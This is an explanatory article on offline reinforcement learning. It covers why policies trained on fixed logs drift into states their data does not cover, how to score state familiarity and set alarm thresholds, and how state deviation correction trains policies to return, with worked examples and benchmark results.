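# Steering offline-trained policies back to the states their data covers

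## Why offline-trained policies drift away from their data

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed log of past behavior, without trying out actions during training. The log may hold patients' treatment histories, recorded conversations with customers, or the movements of a robot under an older controller. This approach is attractive when trial and error is too expensive or would hurt someone. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine. Nobody would let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but records of what physicians did already exist.

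Once deployed, an offline-trained policy can reach states that its training data does not contain. Ordinary offline training gives it no practice in these states, and a small departure from the data can grow step by step into a large one.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually described mathematically as Markov decision processes. At each time step, the environment is in a state s (for a walking robot, its joint angles and velocities). The program, or agent, picks an action a and receives a numerical reward r. The environment then moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

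Most algorithms get there by way of a value function. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards; V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take in s. The two sides of the following equation must agree for every state and action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from the policy at s′.

Actor-critic training uses this equation and alternates between updating two neural networks, the critic and the actor. The critic estimates Q, and its updates shrink the squared gap between the equation's two sides on sampled transitions. The actor is the policy, and its updates shift it toward actions to which the critic assigns high values.

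In online reinforcement learning, the agent collects new transitions by acting in the environment while it learns. In the offline setting, it has only a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′), which the algorithm can reuse any number of times. The behavior policy that produced the data may be an earlier controller or a human operator, and is often a mixture.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

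The first problem with offline training concerns actions. In the equation above, s′ comes from the log but a′ comes from the current policy. If the behavior policy would not have taken a′ in s′, then a′ is an out-of-distribution (OOD) action, and the data does not determine its value. The critic will overestimate some of these values. Because training pushes the actor toward actions with high estimated values, it favors the overestimated ones, and their values feed into the next round of targets. An online agent would try the action, receive a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate. Offline, the agent cannot try the action, so the error persists and spreads, sometimes until the value estimates diverge.

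An out-of-distribution (OOD) state lies outside the dataset support, the region of states that the log covers, and the policy encounters it only after deployment. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that training the critic never requires a value in an OOD state, since both the state s and the next state s′ come from the log, but the policy may still reach such states at test time. The network then returns an action, as it does for any input, even though no training signal has shaped that action.

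Most offline methods go after the first problem. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

α · (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the logged actions), with both averages at logged states.

Minimizing the conservative penalty pushes down the values of actions that the policy favors and holds up those of logged actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty weight α, the critic will, with high probability, not overestimate the policy's value at logged states. Behavior constraints, the other main family of methods, keep the actor's choices close to those of the behavior policy, again at logged states. Neither family trains the policy to act in states missing from the log. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026)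 still call conservatism the field's dominant design principle and note that such methods rarely train on out-of-distribution states explicitly.

Behavior constraints indirectly help keep a policy near the states in its data. A policy that acts almost like the behavior policy will visit almost the same states, provided it has the same starting states and environment. Levine and colleagues point out that limiting the difference in actions also limits the difference in states. But this limit doesn't help a robot that someone has just shoved into a state the behavior policy never visited, because the robot has no actions to imitate there.

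Levine and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a policy can make many mistakes even when the log gives the optimal action for every state in it. If a policy trained on these labels errs with probability ε on logged states, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over an episode of H steps grows as H²ε. If the policy could instead train on the states it visits itself, again with optimal labels, the bound would grow as Hε. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, these terms are 100 and 1, so the first bound allows a mistake at every step. The square arises because any of the H steps can carry the policy out of the data, after which the error rate ε no longer holds and the mistakes may continue until the episode ends. If the policy returned to the data within a few steps, each departure would add only a few mistakes.

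### What counts as leaving, and what causes it

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, give the problem a formal definition. Let d_D(s) be the density of state s in the dataset, and d_π(s) its density among the states that the learned policy π visits in the test environment. The OOD state problem exists if there is a state s with

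d_π(s) > 0 and d_D(s) = 0.

This definition is a yes-or-no condition. A policy meets it if it could visit even one state outside the data, no matter how far outside that state is or how often the policy goes there. Taken literally, the condition is also too easy to meet, because a finite log of continuous states misses almost every exact value. In practice, a state therefore counts as covered if it lies within a chosen threshold of the logged states. State deviation, the gap between the states a deployed policy visits and the dataset support, measures the size of the departure, which the definition leaves out.

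A policy may start in a state its data doesn't cover. *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Shao and colleagues, illustrates this with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its initial state has 17 dimensions, each varying between −0.1 and 0.1. The benchmark log holds up to 1,000,000 samples but only about 1,000 initial states. Halving each of the 17 ranges divides the space of initial states into 2¹⁷ = 131,072 cells, and 1,000 starts can fall in fewer than 1% of them. This count somewhat overstates the danger, because all the starts are small variations on one posture, and a network whose output changes smoothly may cope well with starts that lie between those in the data.

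An offline-trained policy may fail when it starts just outside the states its data covers. Zhang and colleagues built a navigation task in which an agent had to get around an obstacle on a map whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. Every logged trajectory began at a height of 0.8 or below, while the test trajectories began between 0.8 and 0.9. Policies trained with CQL and with BEAR, a behavior-constraint method, kept following the logged behavior from the shifted start and failed. Their own method, which trains the policy on perturbed states, did far better over five runs. They designed the map to expose this weakness, so the result shows that a small shift can make a policy fail, but not how often this happens.

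Randomness in the environment is another cause. The same action in the same state can have several outcomes, and the log may have recorded only some of them, so a policy can take actions found in the data and still reach a state that isn't. Outside disturbances, such as the wind and human interference with robots that Mao and colleagues mention, have the same effect more abruptly. Finally, when training fails to keep the policy close to the behavior policy, the policy takes OOD actions, which lead to OOD states. Preventing OOD actions would remove only this last of the four causes.

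### How the field measures success

Much of the evidence on offline methods comes from D4RL, a collection of datasets and simulators that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, assembled so that researchers could compare algorithms on equal terms. A task pairs a log, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator for testing the finished policy. The locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d) come with logs of differing quality:

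- "random" logs, from an untrained policy
- "medium" logs, from a policy whose training the designers stopped early
- "medium-replay" logs, with everything that policy experienced on the way to the medium level
- "medium-expert" logs, half expert behavior and half worse

Other tasks include mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen and simulated driving. Results appear as a normalized score:

100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return).

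A policy that scores 50 performs halfway between random action and the expert, and scores above 100 are possible. The benchmark is still in use. Kim and Oh (2026) test a multi-step relative of CQL on it in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

The score is only indirect evidence about how a policy handles OOD states. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that D4RL does not explore random environments in depth, and shoves and gusts are absent unless an experimenter adds them. The score also measures reward, which a policy can collect outside its data. Mao and colleagues trained policies on HalfCheetah's medium-expert log, ran them, and plotted 50,000 visited states for each beside 50,000 logged ones. Policies from CQL and from TD3+BC, an actor-critic method with an added pull toward the logged actions, strayed into OOD states of very low value, while the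 policy from their own method stayed almost entirely inside the data. Yet the scores they list for this dataset are 90.7 for TD3+BC and 91.7 for their own method, a difference too small to signal that TD3+BC had strayed. CQL scored 75.6. The plots are two-dimensional projections that distort distances, so they cannot establish how far any policy strayed.

Stronger evidence that unfamiliar states limit performance comes from Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*. They took policies trained offline on six D4RL tasks and continued training them online. During this training, they measured the error between the policies' actions and those of a near-optimal expert on three sets of states: the training log, held-out logged states, and the states the policy itself visited. In many tasks, the error fell on visited states but stayed flat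 on the other two sets. The error on visited states was also the best predictor of return. Park and colleagues conclude that current algorithms may already do about as well as they can on logged states. However, they did not measure how far the visited states were from the log, so some of the improvement may have come from states that were rare in the log rather than absent from it.

### A system small enough to work by hand

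Let the state be a single number s, and let

next state = 1.2s + a.

When the action a is 0, the state s grows by a fifth at every step. The logged states run from −1 to 1, and the logged action is always −0.7s, which halves the state at each step. A learner that copies the log perfectly will also halve the state at each step between −1 and 1.

The log does not determine what the learned policy does at s = 2. Suppose that beyond s = 1 the policy keeps using −0.7, the action it learned at that boundary. A state that starts at 2 then moves to 1.70, 1.34 and 0.91, returning to the data after three steps. A state that starts at 4 moves to 4.10, then 4.22, and keeps growing. The fixed point s = 3.5, which solves s = 1.2s − 0.7, separates the two outcomes. Each step multiplies the distance from 3.5 by 1.2, so a state just below 3.5 moves back toward the data, very slowly at first, and a state just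 above it moves farther away.

An unlucky start, a push, or an OOD action could put the state at 2. For example, at s = 0.5, an action of 1.4 instead of the logged −0.35 gives 2. Whether the state then returns depends on how the network extrapolates. If it had continued the logged rule −0.7s past the boundary, the state would have returned from anywhere, halving at each step (4, 2, 1). If it had output zero outside the data, every state beyond 1 would have moved farther away. The trained network and these two alternatives agree at every logged state, so any loss or validation error computed on the log is the same for all three.

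### Where a practitioner can intervene

Collecting more data can extend the log to more states. Park and colleagues found that adding noise to an expert's actions during data collection, which makes the actions worse but covers more states, generally led to better policies. Another option is to let the policy keep learning so that it adapts after deployment, as Ni and colleagues advocate. There are fewer options when the log is fixed and the policy can no longer be trained.

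One method is to penalize the policy during training whenever it enters states the data does not cover in a learned model of the environment, for instance by sending it to a halt state with a low reward forever. In the example, this would discourage the action 1.4 at s = 0.5, though it would not necessarily teach the policy what to do at 4. To teach that, a second method starts the policy in states outside the data and rewards actions that lead back in, which requires predicting what actions do in those states. A third is to constrain the state distribution, so that the share of time the policy spends in each state stays near that of the log. A fourth leaves the policy unchanged and filters its actions at deployment, replacing any that would carry the state past the last point from which it can return. This requires an estimate of where that point lies; in the example, with the boundary action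 held, it is 3.5.

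## Measuring how familiar a state is

All four approaches need a rule for deciding which states the data covers. Such a rule can compare a familiarity score for each state with a threshold. Some scores apply to states alone, while others apply to state-action pairs and are stricter, because an action can be new to the log even when the state is not. A large distance for the pair (s, a) therefore doesn't show that s is an OOD state. That would require a large distance for every action at s.

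### Density estimates

The most direct score is an estimate of d_D(s), the density of the dataset at s. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on each of the n logged states and averages their heights at s:

d̂(s) = (1/n) · Σᵢ K_h(s − sᵢ),

where K_h is usually a Gaussian of width h, the bandwidth. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, note that this estimate degrades with a badly chosen bandwidth and with the number of dimensions. If a million logged states spread evenly over the 131,072 cells counted earlier for HalfCheetah's 17 dimensions, each cell would hold fewer than eight of them. Narrow bumps would then miss much of the covered region, and wide bumps would blur its edges.

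A cheaper estimate fits a single Gaussian to the log, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and scores a state by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

(s − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (s − μ).

The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. The score works when the logged states form a rough ellipse. If the log comes from a robot driving in circles around a pillar, the mean lies inside the pillar, so a state the robot can never occupy gets the best possible score.

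Neural networks can fit more complicated shapes. A variational autoencoder compresses a state into a short code z and reconstructs the state from it, which yields a lower bound on the log density:

log d(s) ≥ E[log p(s | z)] − KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the reconstruction is good. The second subtracts a penalty when q, the encoder's distribution over codes, differs from a fixed prior p. The bound can be loose, so a low value may come from a poor encoder rather than a rare state. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2025) uses a related bound to steer a policy toward next states where the data is denser. A plain autoencoder drops the penalty and uses only reconstruction error, but it can reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs so well that they look familiar.

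A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that maps states onto a simple distribution p. It gives the model's density exactly:

log d(s) = log p(f(s)) + log |det ∂f/∂s|,

where the determinant corrects for how much f stretches the space around s.

Diffusion models and score matching learn the slope of the log density rather than its value. *CDSA* (Liu, Yang and Li, 2024) adds Gaussian noise σz to the state in a logged state-action pair and trains a network to output −z/σ, which points back toward the original state. A second network does the same for actions. The slope points toward denser data, but it is zero both at a peak and at the bottom of a valley between two clusters, so it can't separate covered from uncovered states on its own. Lyapunov density models also show whether a policy can stay in dense regions, which none of these methods do.

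### Why unfamiliar inputs can get high densities

Training raises a density model's output at logged states. The only constraint on its output elsewhere is that the whole density must integrate to 1. The network's architecture largely determines how the remaining density spreads, and some of it may end up where there is no data.

Even a perfect density model can assign a high density to an unfamiliar input, because inputs can be rare even where the density is highest. Suppose a log records 100 independent sensors, each with a standard normal distribution. The squared distance of a logged state from the mean averages 100, and practically no logged state lies near the mean. Yet the density at the mean is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the density at that typical distance. If all the sensors failed and read zero, the resulting state would have a higher density than any state in the log. With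 17 sensors, the factor is still about 4,900.

One remedy, a typicality test, flags states with unusually high or low density. Another divides a state's density by the density that a broader background model assigns to it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) cites work on both.

### Distance to the nearest logged data

The distance from s to its nearest logged state, minᵢ ‖s − sᵢ‖, requires no assumption about the shape of the data. Ran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to pairs:

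d(s, a) = min over logged pairs (ŝ, â) of ‖(βs, a) − (βŝ, â)‖.

PRDC measures the distance from a state-action pair to the nearest logged pair, using a weight β to set how much a difference in state counts relative to a difference in action. During training, it computes the policy's action at a logged state, finds the logged pair nearest to that state and action, and shifts the policy toward that pair's action while also favoring actions with high estimated values. PRDC does this only at logged states, so it doesn't train the policy to return from unfamiliar states, but the distance can be computed for any state.

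The method can borrow an action from a neighboring state. Ran and colleagues built a line of 102 cells with the goal at the right-hand end. In their hardest log, every action at even positions is −1 (left), and only 1% of the actions at odd positions are +1 (right). The pair (2, +1) is therefore not in the log. Its distance is β to (1, +1) and 2 to (2, −1), so when β is below 2 the formula matches it to the neighboring cell's move to the right. PRDC's policy reached the goal in all 50 test episodes, while BEAR and TD3+BC failed on this log. Borrowing worked because moving right has the same effect in every cell, and it would have failed if moving right from an even cell led into a pit.

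In a small experiment, Ran and colleagues trained four other offline methods, including CQL and TD3+BC, for 3,000 steps on Hopper's medium log and measured the mean distance of the pairs that each policy produced in test episodes. Returns were higher when this distance was smaller. Both quantities may simply have changed as training progressed, so the pattern doesn't establish that staying close caused the higher returns.

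### When density and distance disagree

Suppose the logged states are single numbers, running from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with one outlier at 3. The state 0.5 lies midway between the two ranges, and 3.05 lies just past the outlier.

| Score | State 0.5 | State 3.05 | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest logged state | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Distance to fifth-nearest logged state | 0.12 | 2.08 | 0.5 |
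| Kernel density, h = 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Kernel density, h = 0.02 | 0.000002 | 0.01 | 3.05 |

Which ranking is better depends on why the gap is empty. If those states are missing from the log by chance, a network can interpolate from the data on both sides, whereas the outlier provides only one example of one action. If the gap is an obstacle, the states on either side are a poor basis for predicting what happens there.

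The distance between states also depends on the units of each coordinate. Suppose the log contains a robot at rest at position 0. One new state has the robot at rest 0.3 meters away, and another has it at position 0 but moving at 0.5 meters per second. Their distances from the logged state are 0.3 and 0.5, so the first counts as more familiar. If position is measured in centimeters and speed is still in meters per second, the distances become 30 and 0.5, and the second counts as more familiar. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the units, but it gives a large weight to any coordinate that barely varied in the log, whether or not that coordinate affects the task.

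PRDC's β rescales the state in its search for similar logged data. Ran and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1,000 on Hopper's medium dataset, where 1, 2 and 5 worked well and both extremes did badly. The search nearly ignores the state at 0.1, while at 1,000 it almost always returns the logged action from the same state, so the policy imitates the data. Changing units multiplies all exact densities by the same factor and so preserves their ranking, but a nonlinear change, such as replacing speed with its logarithm, can reorder them.

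### A learned distance function

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, replace the search through the log with a network g(s, a). Their method, DOGE, takes a logged pair (s, a), draws a random action â, and trains g to predict the distance between the two actions by minimizing

E[(‖a − â‖ − g(s, â))²].

The best possible g gives the average distance from â to the logged actions at s. Although g takes both the state and the action as input, it measures only how unusual the action is, given the state. No term in the loss compares s with other states, so a low output at an OOD state is not evidence of coverage. Averaging also hides gaps between logged actions. If the logged actions at s are −1 and +1 in equal numbers, every action between them has an average distance of 1, so the unlogged action 0 gets the same score as the logged action +1.

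This tolerance is deliberate. Li and colleagues want the policy to use unlogged actions inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region containing it, because they found that critics interpolate well and extrapolate poorly. They prove that if x̂ is the logged pair nearest to x, and d is the distance between them, then

|Q(x) − Q(x̂)| ≤ C · (√(min(‖x‖, ‖x̂‖) · d) + 2d),

with C a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network that learns in infinitely small steps. The bound limits how far the critic's estimate can move away from its estimate at the nearest logged pair. Both estimates could still be wrong.

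A test in a maze suggests that policies can sometimes cope with gaps in their training data. Li and colleagues deleted the data from two small areas on a simulated ant's route to its goal. The scores of CQL, TD3+BC and IQL dropped sharply, while DOGE stayed competitive. The deleted areas were close to the remaining data, so a threshold that excluded them would have been stricter than necessary.

### Ensemble disagreement

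Another score comes from training M dynamics models on random resamples of the log and measuring the spread of their predictions:

u(s, a) = (1/M) · Σₘ ‖ŝ′ₘ − s̄′‖²,

where ŝ′ₘ is model m's predicted next state and s̄′ is the mean prediction. Plentiful data should force the models to agree, and sparse data should leave them free to differ. MOReL, a method that trains policies inside a learned model, uses disagreement to decide when to halt.

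But models can also agree where there is no data, because they share training choices. In the system from the previous section, the next state is 1.2s + a and the logged action is always −0.7s, so every logged next state is 0.5s. A linear model ps + qa fits the log perfectly for any of the infinitely many pairs p and q with p − 0.7q = 0.5. With a tiny penalty on large weights, which is common in training, every model arrives at almost the same pair, p ≈ 0.34 and q ≈ −0.23, whichever resample it uses. For s = 0.5 and a = 1.4, they all predict about −0.16, while the true next state is 2. Without the penalty, models that start from different random weights would keep some of those differences and disagree here.

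Variance across an ensemble of critics can also fail to distinguish familiar states from unfamiliar ones. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) changed the mass of a simulated four-legged robot and compared critic variance under familiar and unfamiliar masses. In two ensemble methods, PBRL and RORL, the variance did not separate the two conditions. In two others, EDAC and DARL, it separated them only at some stages of training. Their own method, UARL, separated them consistently, but its critics had trained on extra simulations with altered masses, under a loss that encouraged disagreement there, which gave it an advantage on this kind of change.

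The scores also differ in cost:

| Score | Input | Preparation | Work per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | State or pair | None | Compare with all n logged points |
| Autoencoder, flow or diffusion model | State or pair | Train one or more networks | One pass or a few |
| Nearest neighbor | State or pair | Build a search tree | Grows as log n on average |
| DOGE's distance | Action, given state | Train one network | One pass |
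| Ensemble disagreement | Usually a pair | Train M networks | M passes |

Ran and colleagues found that PRDC trained faster than CQL on Hopper's medium log, but they warn that its search may become a bottleneck with large logs or image inputs.

### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, a practitioner can hold out some trajectories, fit the score to the rest, and score the held-out states. The practitioner should hold out whole trajectories because consecutive states are nearly identical. A state held out on its own would have close neighbors from the same trajectory in the fitting data, so its distance would be misleadingly small, and the resulting threshold would flag too many states in new trajectories.

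One can set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the held-out scores, where higher scores mean less familiar states. About 1% of covered states then trigger a false alarm, or about ten in an episode of 1,000 steps. If each alarm stops a robot, it makes more sense to limit the chance of a false alarm per episode. With 99 held-out trajectories, one can record the highest score in each and use the fifth-largest of these maxima as the threshold. The highest score of a new trajectory from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the trajectory has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm. This guarantee covers the behavior policy's trajectories and no longer applies once the learned policy visits a different mix of states.

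Held-out logs contain only covered states, so they can be used to estimate how often a familiarity measure wrongly flags a covered state, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one. Estimating the miss rate requires states from outside the data, such as perturbed states, and the estimate holds only for the kind of unfamiliar state tested.

A false alarm can make a policy stop needlessly or give up a useful action. When Li and colleagues tightened DOGE's threshold to the 30% quantile of its distances on the data, the constraint excluded near-optimal policies, while looser settings did relatively well. When a detector misses an OOD state, the policy relies on value estimates and predictions that no data supports, and a recovery method may even steer toward that state. If a false alarm does harm f and a miss does harm m, flagging a state when the probability that it is OOD exceeds f / (f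 + m) minimizes expected harm. For a robot whose fall is 99 times as harmful as a needless stop, that threshold is 1%.

Danesh and colleagues used a threshold to decide whether to deploy a policy on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. They collected ten runs on the real robot under a safe controller and computed the critics' variance on them. The variance exceeded the threshold, so they trained the policy further on a wider range of body masses, which brought the variance below it. The robot then walked on three surfaces with a 3 kg load without failures. These trials support approving the retrained policy, but they don't show whether rejecting the original was correct, which could only be tested by running it.

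### Comparisons in reinforcement learning

Recent benchmarks compare such scores by injecting faults into a running policy's sensors, actions or environment. They measure AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors against nine faults in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Several detectors reliably found corrupted observations, but delayed observations and faults that depend on the agent's actions were difficult to detect.

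Many scores rise over an episode even when nothing is wrong, so comparing steps from different times can mislead. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty step with the same time step in a fault-free run. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 under this stricter test.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six environments. Their own detector, which contrasts a forward dynamics model with a reverse one, had the highest AUROC, 0.958. A simpler version with only the forward model did not differ significantly in AUROC and raised alarms sooner, and they recommend it instead. Averaging the score over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC at one fault severity, four times the gain from including actions in the models. At a threshold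 that caught 95% of faulty steps, the best detector still flagged 12.8% of normal ones.

A detector that is good at catching faults may still miss states that the training data doesn't cover. A robot that leaves its usual corridor for an empty hall is in an unfamiliar state, but its wheels work as before, so a dynamics model may predict every step correctly and raise no alarm. Mittag and colleagues recognize this limitation and tried adding a Mahalanobis score on state-action pairs, but it brought no discernible benefit. Since the faults they injected affected sensors, actuators or dynamics, the experiment did not directly test whether the score would detect an unfamiliar place such as the hall.

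## Training on perturbed states with a learned dynamics model

A practitioner can use a familiarity score to recognize states outside the data, but the policy still has to learn how to act in them, and the log contains no examples. State deviation correction (SDC), the method that Zhang and colleagues tried on their navigation map, creates artificial examples by slightly shifting a logged state and having the policy act from there in a learned model of the environment. It then penalizes the policy if the predicted next state differs from those that usually followed the original state.

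### The training procedure

SDC uses two learned models. The dynamics model M predicts the next state from a state and an action. It is an ensemble of networks that each output the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, where the variance represents randomness in the environment. The transition model U is a conditional variational autoencoder that takes a state but no action, and generates next states like those that followed it in the log. Its samples therefore reflect what the behavior policy tended to do in that state.

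Each round of training has seven steps:

1. Sample a batch of logged transitions and update M and U on them.
2. Perturb each logged state s to get ŝ = s + βε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and β is a small constant.
3. Feed ŝ to the policy to get an action â.
4. Feed ŝ and â to M to get predicted next states ŝ′.
5. Feed the original state s to U to get recovery targets s̄′, the covered states to which the policy should return.
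6. Update the policy so that ŝ′ comes closer to s̄′, while also favoring actions with high estimated values at s.
7. Update the critics.

SDC doesn't check whether the perturbed state ŝ is out of distribution. Near the edge of the data, the noise can push a state outside the covered region, but where the data is dense it usually produces another covered state.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Steps 4 and 5 each produce a distribution of next states, so SDC needs a distance between distributions. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. For distributions p and q,

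MMD(p, q) = max over f in F of (E[f(x)] − E[f(y)]), with x drawn from p and y from q.

F is a set of smooth functions of limited size. Without the size limit, multiplying f by a million would make any difference a million times larger. A kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two points are, determines which functions belong to F. SDC uses a Gaussian kernel of width w, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2w²). For kernels of this kind, Gretton and colleagues show that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

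The maximum has a closed form, so nobody has to search for f. With n samples xᵢ from M and m samples yⱼ from U, the estimate is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(yⱼ, yⱼ′).

The estimate is large when the samples within each set resemble each other more than they resemble the other set. Zhang and colleagues draw only four samples from each model, so the estimate is noisy. It also usually exceeds zero, even for identical distributions, because the first and third sums include comparisons of each sample with itself.

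If each model always produced a single point, the formula would reduce to 2 − 2k(x, y). For nearby points, the MMD is roughly their distance divided by w. For points many widths apart, MMD² levels off at 2, and moving x slightly barely changes it, so the policy receives almost no training signal. This is one reason to keep β small, and Zhang and colleagues found that performance dropped when it was large.

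### The objective

SDC trains the policy to

maximize E[Q(s, a)], with a drawn from π at s,

subject to E[MMD(M(ŝ, π(ŝ)), U(s))] ≤ η,

with the threshold η set to 0.05. To train a network under this constraint, SDC turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The policy's loss becomes

L(π) = −E[Q(s, a)] + λ · (E[MMD(M(ŝ, π(ŝ)), U(s))] − η).

The weight λ rises when the average discrepancy exceeds 0.05 and falls when it is smaller, but never drops below zero. Because the constraint applies to an average over the log, a policy can satisfy it and still recover badly from some perturbed states. The value term applies only at the logged state s, so the loss does not favor high-value actions at ŝ.

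SDC cannot train the policy at ŝ by imitation, because the log has no action for that state. Instead, it uses the dynamics model to work out how the action should change. If θ stands for the policy's weights, the chain rule gives

∂MMD/∂θ = ∂MMD/∂ŝ′ · ∂ŝ′/∂â · ∂â/∂θ.

The middle factor is how much the predicted next state changes with the action, and computing it requires M. SDC holds M fixed during this update and sends no gradient into U. Otherwise, training could shrink the discrepancy by making M predict familiar states regardless of the action, or by moving U's targets to the states the policy was already reaching.

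Zhang and colleagues predict only one step ahead because the model is most accurate over one step, and because they want the policy to return as soon as it leaves the data. In a long rollout, each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors build up. Suppose a system multiplies its state by 1.2 at every step, but a model has learned 1.3. Starting from 1.1, the model predicts 1.43 after one step, while the true value is 1.32. After ten steps, it predicts 15.2, while the true value is 6.8.

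SDC teaches only corrections that a single action can make. A robot that has fallen onto its side needs many actions to stand up, and the first may not bring it any closer to an upright logged state.

### The correction worked by hand

In the running example, the next state is 1.2s + a, and the logged action −0.7 takes the state from 1 to 0.5. If the noise shifts the state from 1 to 1.1 and the policy still chooses −0.7, the next state is 0.62 rather than 0.5. The next state increases with the action, so the gradient lowers the action toward −0.82, which leads to 0.5.

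With a kernel of width 1 and deterministic models, the MMD between 0.62 and 0.5 is about 0.12, more than twice the threshold. If the threshold applied to this state alone, it would allow next states between 0.45 and 0.55, which correspond to actions between −0.87 and −0.77.

The correction can also help farther out. If the policy keeps using −0.82 beyond 1.1, the point past which the state never returns moves from 3.5 to 4.1. A state that starts at 4, which previously grew without limit, would then return, though very slowly. But this depends on how the network extrapolates, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never produces a training state near 4.

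This calculation assumes that M has learned the true dynamics. In the linear model fitted to this log in the previous section, about 0.34s − 0.23a, the action's coefficient has the wrong sign. With that model, the gradient would raise the action from −0.7 to about −0.56, and the real next state would be 0.76, farther from the target than with no correction. A log with several different actions in similar states would prevent this error.

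Even without the correction, the next state, 0.62, lies inside the data. SDC still penalizes it because the target is the state that would have followed s, rather than any covered state. Jiang and colleagues, who proposed the variational method that steers toward denser data, argue that such strict matching can keep a policy from finding better paths that are also safe.

### Results on the map and on D4RL

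The clearest evidence that SDC keeps a policy near its data comes from the navigation map, where it outperformed CQL and BEAR from starts just outside the logged range. The state is the agent's two-dimensional position, and the action is its velocity. The agent loses 0.1 per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. Zhang and colleagues plotted the visited positions directly, without a distorting projection, and found that SDC's agent stayed in the logged region while BEAR's left it. SDC failed when they made η too large, which suggests that the constraint matters and not just the critic.

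For HalfCheetah's medium-expert log, they collected 100,000 states by running each trained policy and projected them into two dimensions. SDC's policy produced fewer outliers than those of CQL and BEAR. Its score was also much higher than CQL's, but the advantage varied greatly across D4RL:

| Dataset | CQL | SDC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 62.4 | 101.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 58.0 | 91.3 |
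| Walker2d, medium | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 26.7 | 30.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 48.6 | 48.2 |
| Walker2d, expert | 153.9 | 108.3 |

Each score is an average over four training runs. Zhang and colleagues also list other baselines, but for five of them the Walker2d medium-expert scores are identical to the medium-replay scores, probably because of a copying error.

They then mixed expert data with data from a random policy, keeping the total at a million samples. With 90% random data, SDC scored 70.2 on HalfCheetah and CQL scored 34.7. On Hopper, the two methods were within two points of each other until the random share reached 90%, where SDC led by 108.5 to 102.2. On Walker2d, the results were erratic:

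| Random share, Walker2d | CQL | SDC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| 60% | 81.5 | 65.9 |
| 70% | 48.3 | 85.5 |
| 80% | 50.5 | 49.8 |
| 90% | 17.6 | 26.8 |

SDC's score rose by almost 20 points when the share of expert data fell from 40% to 30%. Reducing expert data should not improve the score, so four runs are probably too few to measure the difference between the methods on this robot.

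These mixtures test more than recovery, because adding random data removes expert examples but can widen the range of covered states. It also affects the recovery targets, since U learns from every logged transition. Where random and expert trajectories overlap, most of U's samples will lead where the random policy went. Value-aware targets address this weakness.

### How much the correction contributes

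SDC trains its critics with CQL's conservative penalty, so its scores do not isolate the effect of the correction term. When Mao and colleagues removed the penalty, training diverged. The correction term constrains the states that actions lead to, and two different actions can lead to nearly the same state. The critic can therefore overestimate an action that is missing from the data even when that action satisfies the constraint.

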